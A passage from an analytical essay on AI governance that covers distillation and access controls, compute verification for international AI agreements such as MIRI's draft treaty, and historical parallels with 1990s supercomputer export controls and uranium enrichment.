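Distillation makes it more valuable to control access to the strongest models. Only a few companies have such models, and they can refuse customers, close suspicious accounts, hide the models' reasoning or delay release. Anthropic says its newer safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Sources cited in the same article said the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, one company's safeguards achieve little unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

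Access to a model is harder to control than a shipment of chips. A company can ban an account, but it can't take back answers the customer has already saved, and a single request for training data may look the same as an ordinary customer's question. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Open models can also serve as teachers, as R1 did for the Qwen students. Once an open model reaches a capability, other developers can copy it without a closed model, so access controls protect that capability only for the length of the open-weight lag.

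Large-scale inference is a longer-lasting chokepoint because it still takes many chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A company with few chips can use a copied model for its own work, but it can't serve millions of customers or run research agents on the same scale as the leaders.

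Chip controls therefore still limit harms that require running AI at large scale, such as mass surveillance or thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks, although this limit weakens as models of any given ability become cheaper to run. The controls do much less against harms that require only one copy of a model. Someone seeking help to design a pathogen may need only one capable model and modest hardware. If the model's weights are already public, closing the person's account or restricting the supply of chips for large-scale use would not stop them.

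## What inspectors can still verify as training shrinks

Chip controls and account bans aim to keep people from gaining a capability. Verification is for governments that have agreed to limit AI training and want evidence that the others are keeping to the limit. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on how well states can check each other's compliance. Inspectors would ideally check for dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Compute is easier to check in advance, as long as the forbidden training run needs a lot of it.

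### Locating chips and checking their use

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that inspectors could begin with simple methods: visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and a hidden site may be hard to find.

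The next step is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Training runs get harder for inspectors to detect as they shrink. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 65 percent of its capacity for 90 days, so inspectors could detect it even from rough records. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take only 0.65 percent, so the records would have to be a hundred times as precise. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years.

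Inspectors may also need to tell training from inference, since an agreement could let companies run existing models for customers but forbid them from training new ones. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and constantly exchange the weight updates they compute. In inference, each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for DeepSeek-R1, each group of chips would exchange about 100 billion bytes a second in training and about 1 million in inference. An agreement could therefore cap the traffic between groups of chips at a level that permits inference but makes large-scale training impractically slow.

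### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to collect such evidence, called layers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
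|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, to check total activity | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
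| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three layers need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect violators could probably get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development, though physical inspections can often replace them. They consider verification of many agreements feasible even in the near term, given enough political will, but say that ruling out large training runs is difficult.

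Confidentiality is another obstacle. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) requires that checks not compromise a system's security or reveal proprietary information. Rerunning a company's jobs could expose its code and data, so inspectors would need computers that neither side can use to spy on the other.

Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Once a dangerous capability can be trained with much less compute than that, their favourable conclusions no longer apply to it.

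### The agreement MIRI proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require much finer checks. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, believe that AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI until the risks are under control. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

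The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, would have to be in a declared facility.

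Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would continuously verify on site how the chips were used. If they could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

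Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a two-year run would be unprecedented and might be detected, but concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

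The limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to a single H100 in about 2.5 years to keep the same level of assurance. At tenfold a year, it would have to drop that far in 1.2 years. This is a large part of why the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

### From 32,000 chips to 16

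The same cluster limit leaves a wider margin for capabilities that take more compute. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, the level at which the 2023 US order required companies to report their runs. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip produces

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

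The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16 yields about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in the same time, so the run is 2,000 times too big for it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the gap closes after

*t* = ln 2,000 ÷ ln *r* years

This gives 6.9 years at threefold a year, 3.3 years at tenfold and 1.9 years at sixtyfold.

These figures depend on inspectors being able to find every cluster larger than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are less confident about smaller sites. The table combines their judgements with the assumptions above to show when the capability would fit on a cluster of each size.

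| H100s in cluster | How easy it is to find | FLOP in 90 days | Years at 3x | Years at 10x | Years at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

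If inspectors can't find clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, the margin at the slow rate is 3.2 years, not 6.9. The legal limit on unmonitored clusters therefore matters less than the smallest cluster that inspectors can find.

The other assumptions matter less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Raising that rate from threefold to sixtyfold a year shortens the 6.9 years by five. A run that lasts a year instead of 90 days cuts the gap from 2,000-fold to about 500-fold and the time to 5.7 years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which would make the gap about 800-fold and the time 6.1 years.

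A capability that needs only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today takes 20 times as much compute as the small cluster can supply. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that gap closes in 2.7 years. This assumes that small runs benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do. If they benefit less, the gap closes more slowly, but distillation from a stronger model could close part of it at once. Sixteen chips may also lack the memory to train a very large model efficiently, even if they could perform enough operations.

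The agreement limits computing performance instead of the number of chips, so newer chips would not loosen the limit. But they would make a cluster just below the limit cheaper to own. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, the same capacity will cost about $130,000 after 3.3 years, and far more people will be able to afford it.

### Small sites and distributed training

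Distributed training is harder to detect because each site that shares a run can be too small to stand out. Small sites are also harder to tell apart from the clusters that companies and universities use for ordinary work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports simulations in which distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware too small to require monitoring.

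Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, which could multiply their work. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fill 200 sites of 100,000 chips each, or 1.25 million clusters of 16. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, monitors just over 700 declared facilities.

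According to *The Closing Window*, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing performance today, so inspectors could account for most of it without visiting every small cluster. But a small remainder can be enough for a forbidden run. At the rate used above, reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, or 0.0016 percent of those sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to account for because they may not appear in the sales and financial records that inspectors would use to trace them.

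Negotiators could limit an agreement to what inspectors can detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. An AI agreement could permit every training run too small for inspectors to detect. At first, this might exempt few dangerous runs, but more of them would become small enough to be exempt as training became more efficient.

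### Why nobody can prove a model is gone

Once a training run has finished, inspectors can watch an operator destroy its chips but not the trained model. MIRI's agreement would require a certificate when chips are destroyed.

A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. According to *The Closing Window*, the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many groups of chips at once and regularly save its weights in case something fails. Even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole run, someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware without the logs recording it, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, so a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

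Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was running the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek-R1's 671 gigabytes of weights, for example, would fit within the 1,280 gigabytes that MIRI's agreement permits in an unmonitored cluster. For such a model, the verifiability score falls as soon as training ends, even if algorithms improve slowly afterwards.

Scher and colleagues accept this limit for older models. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights. Their agreement would let people keep using these models but ban training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It therefore depends on taking effect before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

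### What could raise the score

Better verification could offset some of the effect of smaller training runs. A chip register would help most if inspectors tracked new chips from the factory to their final location, since they would not have to find those chips later. The register would still need to include chips already sold because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

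Location checks could reduce the need for visits. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location, which may make the method more acceptable to owners. The check depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it fails if someone extracts the key.

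Hardware monitoring has advanced furthest in small tests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested limits on traffic between two machines, each with two older Nvidia chips. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second, still below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte, although loading a model briefly exceeded it. The limit withstood basic attempts to evade it, including a training method that needs less communication. But the test used only four chips, with much slower connections inside each machine than production clusters have, and they consider further improvements in distributed training the main threat to their approach.

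Another test relied on a chip's telemetry, meaning routine readings such as its power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses these readings to judge whether a chip is training a model, without access to the data on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. The disguised jobs make this a harder test than one with only honest operators, but 152 jobs are few compared with the variety of jobs in a commercial data centre.

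Researchers have also worked on checking whether operators ran the inference they declared. Chips do not always produce identical results when repeating a calculation, so an inspector who reruns a job may have to accept an approximate match, which leaves room for hidden information. MIRI reports that its researcher Naci Cankaya reproduced inference outputs exactly by recording how the operator had arranged its hardware and software. The inspector did not need the same hardware as the operator.

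Other proposals have not yet reached that stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite physical prototypes of network taps by two other groups, Ulyssean and Amodo. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a full system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. According to the paper, checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, will probably not be enough.

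*The Closing Window* says such mechanisms must move beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that a few initial measures might take about a year to implement, and that sturdier security features on chips might be possible after two years of work. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and in late 2025 they thought on-chip controls strong enough for use between rival states were still two to five years away. At tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the gap in the 16-chip example closes in 3.3 years, so the strongest tools could arrive too late to help with that capability.

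Limits on memory could help sooner. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chips also have to store the changes to the weights and other intermediate results. A cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters therefore makes it harder to train large models on them, even when many clusters work together. A lower cap would make this harder still, but inspectors would have to monitor more owners.

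Interviews with researchers depend less on how much compute a project uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could notice if some of them disappeared into a secret project. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also reveal a project whose chips inspectors had missed. However, a smaller training run may need fewer staff, and a small, loyal group is less likely to include a whistleblower. AI systems that can do research would further reduce the number of staff needed.

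### How the two scores can separate

Either the chokepoint score or the verifiability score could fail first for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so a company with $1 million could buy 32, which produce about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, the company could afford the training run after about 4.6 years.

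If inspectors can find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, the capability becomes hard to verify after 3.2 years, before the company can afford it. If a good register lets them find every cluster above 16 chips, it becomes hard to verify after 6.9 years. In that case, the company can afford the capability while inspectors can still find its cluster.

Political decisions can also change one score without changing the other. US rules on selling H200s to China changed within months, but the changes did not help inspectors see how Chinese companies used the chips they already had. Those companies owned roughly one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 30 times as many as the example run needs, so export controls alone can no longer prevent a run of that size in China. Inspectors could still check for one if China let them into its data centres.

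## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

The United States controlled exports of fast computers long before it restricted AI chips. During the Cold War, it worked with its allies to keep them out of communist countries, which could have used them to design weapons or break codes. As computing power became cheaper, US officials had to keep raising the speed at which a computer counted as a security risk. This is probably the closest historical test of the erosion argument.

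### From named machines to MTOPS

*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), explains that until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them. In January 1985, the Commerce Department stopped controlling exports of early models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then needed a way to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

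Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly how many operations its processors could perform and how many bits each number contained. The formula ignored software, so it gave a theoretical maximum rather than the computer's speed on a real task.

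By 1993, the limit covered workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). That September, the Clinton administration proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS. Johnston writes as if this increase happened, but according to Goodman and colleagues, talks with Japan produced a limit of only 1,500 MTOPS, which took effect in February 1994.

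### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996, the United States began setting different export limits for four groups of countries. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, described the system in *Export Controls* (1998) and later changes in *Export Controls* (2000). The table shows the fastest computer, in MTOPS, that a company could export without an individual licence.

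| Tier | Examples | January 1996 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned | Exports essentially banned |

The tier 3 limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and to 190,000 in March 2002. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite reports that Intel's new Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips had a performance of 190,000 MTOPS.

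Exporters to tier 3 still had to meet the conditions of a licence exception. In December 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003) raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000, so slower computers needed no licence at all unless they were going to embargoed or sanctioned countries. The change implemented a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. For a civilian buyer in China, the limit had risen 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

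### When a limit makes sense

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to help set the 1996 limits. Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls rested on three premises: some important security problems require high-performance computers, some countries of concern are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

They turned these premises into a test with two bounds. The lower bound is the power of the fastest computer that a country of concern can obtain or build despite export controls. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding important military use above the lower bound. A control limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without stopping anyone, while one above the upper bound allows exports of computers powerful enough for an important military use. In the notation used earlier for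 AI, the lower bound is *A*, the power needed for a military use is *C*, and controls on that use make sense only while *C* exceeds *A*.

In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound, the computing power that anyone could already get, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Above the 1995 bound, they found a group of research and design uses that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group at about 10,000 that included battlefield surveillance and the defence of ships against cruise missiles. The first group therefore started at less than twice the bound, and export controls would stop restricting it within about two years.

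Most of the uses the study examined no longer required computers that governments could control. Many research and design tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and the study concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter aircraft, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer.

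These uses were unlikely to become controllable again. Once a computer has solved a problem of a given size, any comparable computer can solve it too, and better algorithms reduce the computing power required. The controls could stay useful only if new military uses appeared that needed much more power than the old ones.

### How small machines raised the lower bound

Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was from features such as its size, how many units the manufacturer sold and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Traditional supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on the manufacturer's support. Workstations were small, and resellers sold many of them, so the manufacturer often did not know where a machine had gone. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its launch.

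Workstation makers were also putting several processors in each machine. A customer could buy a small version and add processor boards later, usually without changing any software. One model from Cray, the best-known supercomputer company, held up to 64 processors and let owners add them while it was running. A buyer could therefore import a computer that was below the export limit and later upgrade it past the limit.

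Countries of concern could also build fast machines from ordinary chips. India's weather bureau installed a Cray in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian institutes built their own computers. In 1992 they introduced one that combined 64 processors to perform up to 1.5 billion operations a second.

In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues gave little weight to clusters, which are separate computers networked to work on one problem. This probably made their forecast too low. In May 1999, an advisory committee told the Commerce Department that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was more than four times the level that Goodman and colleagues had expected the lower bound to pass by the end of the decade, and 2.5 times the tier 3 limit that the government set in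 August 2000.

However, a cluster's rating overstated its practical value. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand without a vendor's software. Some military tasks also didn't divide well among separate machines.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in a 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Computing had many military uses, but it was increasingly difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that would suffer severely without a computer that governments could still control. A Bureau of Export Administration press release on the study attributed the change to faster processors,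 better connections between them, machines that were easier to expand, and networking. By then, buyers could order new and used high-performance computers by mail.

### The fight over relaxing the limits

Computer companies argued that the limits restricted ordinary products and gave sales to foreign competitors. An executive at Sun Microsystems complained in 1993 about losing business to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers that faced no such controls. The American Electronics Association said customers could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer by replacing its main circuit board, like "a Lego set". Opponents of looser controls feared that the United States was helping other countries build weapons. One of them, Stephen Bryen, called looser controls a "prescription for proliferation".

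Some sales supported the critics' case. After the 1996 change, 17 US computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In 1997, a Sun computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and was later returned to the United States.

GAO's 1998 report found that the Stanford study behind the new limits had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not estimated what it would cost to control them. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, but it covered only American uses because the government had not collected the data needed for that assessment. The executive branch made no threat assessment of its own before raising the limits. Licences for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997.

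GAO also disputed the claim about foreign competition, finding that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign manufacturers without restrictions. This weakens the industry's case more than the Stanford study's, which depended largely on American machines reaching forbidden buyers through resellers. The sums at stake were also fairly small, at least by 2004, when China took about 3 percent of US exports of computers and components. That figure doesn't measure how much more China would have bought without controls.

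By December 2000, GAO had concluded that the system was ineffective, because limits on single machines could not stop anyone from linking many uncontrolled ones. It still considered the president's reasons for raising the limits inadequate, because he had not addressed clusters or explained how military uses at the new levels would affect US security. In testimony that year, GAO had also complained that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The finding about clusters supported the view that the old limits could not remain effective, but it did not show that each increase was safe.

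Checking on exported computers became harder as well. A law passed in 1997 required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country. The visits could confirm where a machine was but not how it was being used, and China allowed none until 1998. By January 2002, about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling. In the terms used for AI, cheaper computing had lowered the verifiability score along with the chokepoint score.

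### The formula that replaced MTOPS

The United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in April 2006. This measure counts only operations on 64-bit floating-point numbers, the precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need. It is measured in weighted teraflops, which are trillions of operations a second, adjusted for processor type.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives two main reasons for replacing MTOPS. MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for sound and video, so an ordinary computer could look up to twice as powerful for science as it was. It also treated clusters of cheap processors as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and did better on some important military tasks.

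The new formula multiplies a vector processor's peak speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary machine above 2.5 trillion. Officials chose this level partly because China already had clusters of ordinary processors among the world's 500 fastest computers. They stopped trying to control such clusters and concentrated on specialised machines that few companies made.

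### How quickly a fixed number ages

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already warned that fixed limits for supercomputers were obsolete and suggested indexing them to performance. Governments instead revised each limit separately. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year, but the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 lasted from January 1996 until at least July 1999. They estimated that uncontrollable computers passed this limit in 1997. GAO's criticism applies to that estimate too, since nobody had measured the uncontrollable level. But by 2004 ordinary new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 limit.

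The 1997 law slowed revisions by requiring the president to justify increases in the limits to Congress and imposing a six-month wait on some of them. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on high-performance computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept the controls because the law required it. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. Officials also overlooked some old limits, and in 2006 one anti-terrorism rule still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s.

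Indexing the MTOPS limit would have reduced these delays, but the unit would still have overrated cheap processors. A higher limit would only have ended the government's attempts to control the computers it released, without restoring control over them.

### How control returned

Governments continued to control computing hardware after the MTOPS system collapsed. The 2004 government review behind the new formula identified a class of machines that governments could still restrict, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit for them. In October 2022, the US expanded its controls to cover the advanced chips used for AI.

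Two conditions had changed since the 1990s. AI training now required far more computing power than a restricted buyer could easily assemble, and Goodman and colleagues had said the controls would need such a use. They had warned against assuming that no new demanding uses would appear as the existing ones became easy. The government also moved the control point from complete computers, which many companies could assemble, to chips, which only a few companies supplied.

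The 2006 formula excluded calculations on numbers with short bit lengths because cheap processors handled them so easily. AI chips do most of their work with such numbers, so the measure in current US chip rules, total processing performance, counts these calculations.

However, governments regained control only over the new use. The 2022 controls did not make it harder to design an F-22 or a basic nuclear weapon with an ordinary computer. If AI follows the same pattern, governments may regain control over the most advanced systems of a later period, while the capabilities they lost control of earlier remain available.

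### Machine speed and model ability

MTOPS limits applied to a machine's speed, whatever software it ran. Goodman and colleagues knew that better algorithms reduced the computing power a task needed, but they expected military uses and methods to change more slowly than hardware. In AI, methods seem to improve faster than hardware. The standard historical estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given task threefold each year, while AI chips' performance per dollar grows by about 50%. A chip limit that keeps pace with hardware could therefore still fall behind what the chips can do.

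Anyone with enough hardware can run a published AI model, whereas in the 1990s a faster computer in one laboratory did not make computers elsewhere faster. A 1998 Department of Energy study, which GAO summarised, found that the value of high-performance computers to a nuclear programme depended heavily on data from past tests. An AI model, by contrast, already contains much of what it learned from its training data, so its users may need less knowledge of their own.

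The politics of updating a limit may also differ for AI. As computers improved, officials raised the MTOPS limits, which let companies export more products and pleased the industry. A limit on training compute meant to contain a fixed AI capability would have to fall as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rule, so the companies that wanted higher limits in the 1990s would have reason to oppose it.

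## Whether AI is heading towards biotechnology or software

If AI stops resembling nuclear technology, it could come to resemble biotechnology or software. In the biotechnology case, many people have the skill to do something dangerous, but they still need physical inputs, and suppliers can check who is buying. The chokepoint score is medium, and the verifiability score is low because a small laboratory is easy to hide. In the software case, both scores are low because copies cost almost nothing and no physical input is scarce enough to give anyone control.

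The technologies in Vermeer's matrix have also changed position. Nuclear technology, biotechnology and encryption all became easier to obtain after governments first tried to control them, but the results differed.

### Nuclear technology after the centrifuge

A country that wants a uranium bomb must first enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to about 90 percent. The first large American plants used gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly faster. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas in a tube at very high speed, so the heavier molecules collect at the wall.

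Each stage of a plant multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most a separation factor *α*. Going from 0.7 to 90 percent multiplies that ratio about 1,280 times, so the minimum number of stages is

*n* = ln 1,280 ÷ ln *α*

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a separation factor of no more than 1.004 for diffusion and 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. With these values, the formula gives about 1,800 stages for diffusion and 39 for a centrifuge with a factor of 1.2. The centrifuge result agrees with the paper's figure of 30 to 40 stages for early machines.

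Fewer stages make a plant smaller and harder to find. Wood and colleagues put a centrifuge plant's power use at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Infrared cameras can't pick out a centrifuge plant, and it leaks so little gas that inspectors can't detect the gas from more than a few kilometres away. A plant that makes reactor fuel can switch to making weapons material within days, possibly before other governments can respond.

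The costs fell just as sharply. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, who compares a diffusion plant that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit with a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria. The centrifuge plant could run on one diesel generator and make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it would have cost perhaps $20 million in 2014.

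Better design produced much of this change. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarises Kemp's history of what followed. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner by the Soviet Union after the war, and his colleagues made the machines reliable with a needle-point bearing, looser supports and an electromagnetic drive. Most of the engineering behind these changes was about fifty years old. Like a better training algorithm, the new design did the same job with far less equipment. The United States tried to classify the technology in 1960, but Zippe had already demonstrated it in Europe and America.

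Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared slowly during the 1970s and 1980s.

Yet few countries have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine, whereas President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Kemp's explanation is mainly political. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb. They faced no threat that justified the damage to their alliances and trade, and many had come to see giving up such weapons as part of responsible conduct. Libya and possibly Iraq wanted weapons but struggled to run a research programme. Kemp's evidence suggests that export controls did less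 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than one might infer from the small number of nuclear states, though it does not rule out that they delayed some countries.

Verification also has gaps. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the day after the declaration, but the Israeli and American bombing campaign began that same day, and Iran has not let them in since.

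Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose arguments Hatz reviews, object that AI is digital and hard to detect. Centrifuges are also hard to detect, so this difference is smaller than it seems. A more important difference is that political pressure has persuaded governments that value their alliances to hold back, but it may work much less well on thousands of companies or on an individual with a downloaded model.

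### Screening synthetic DNA

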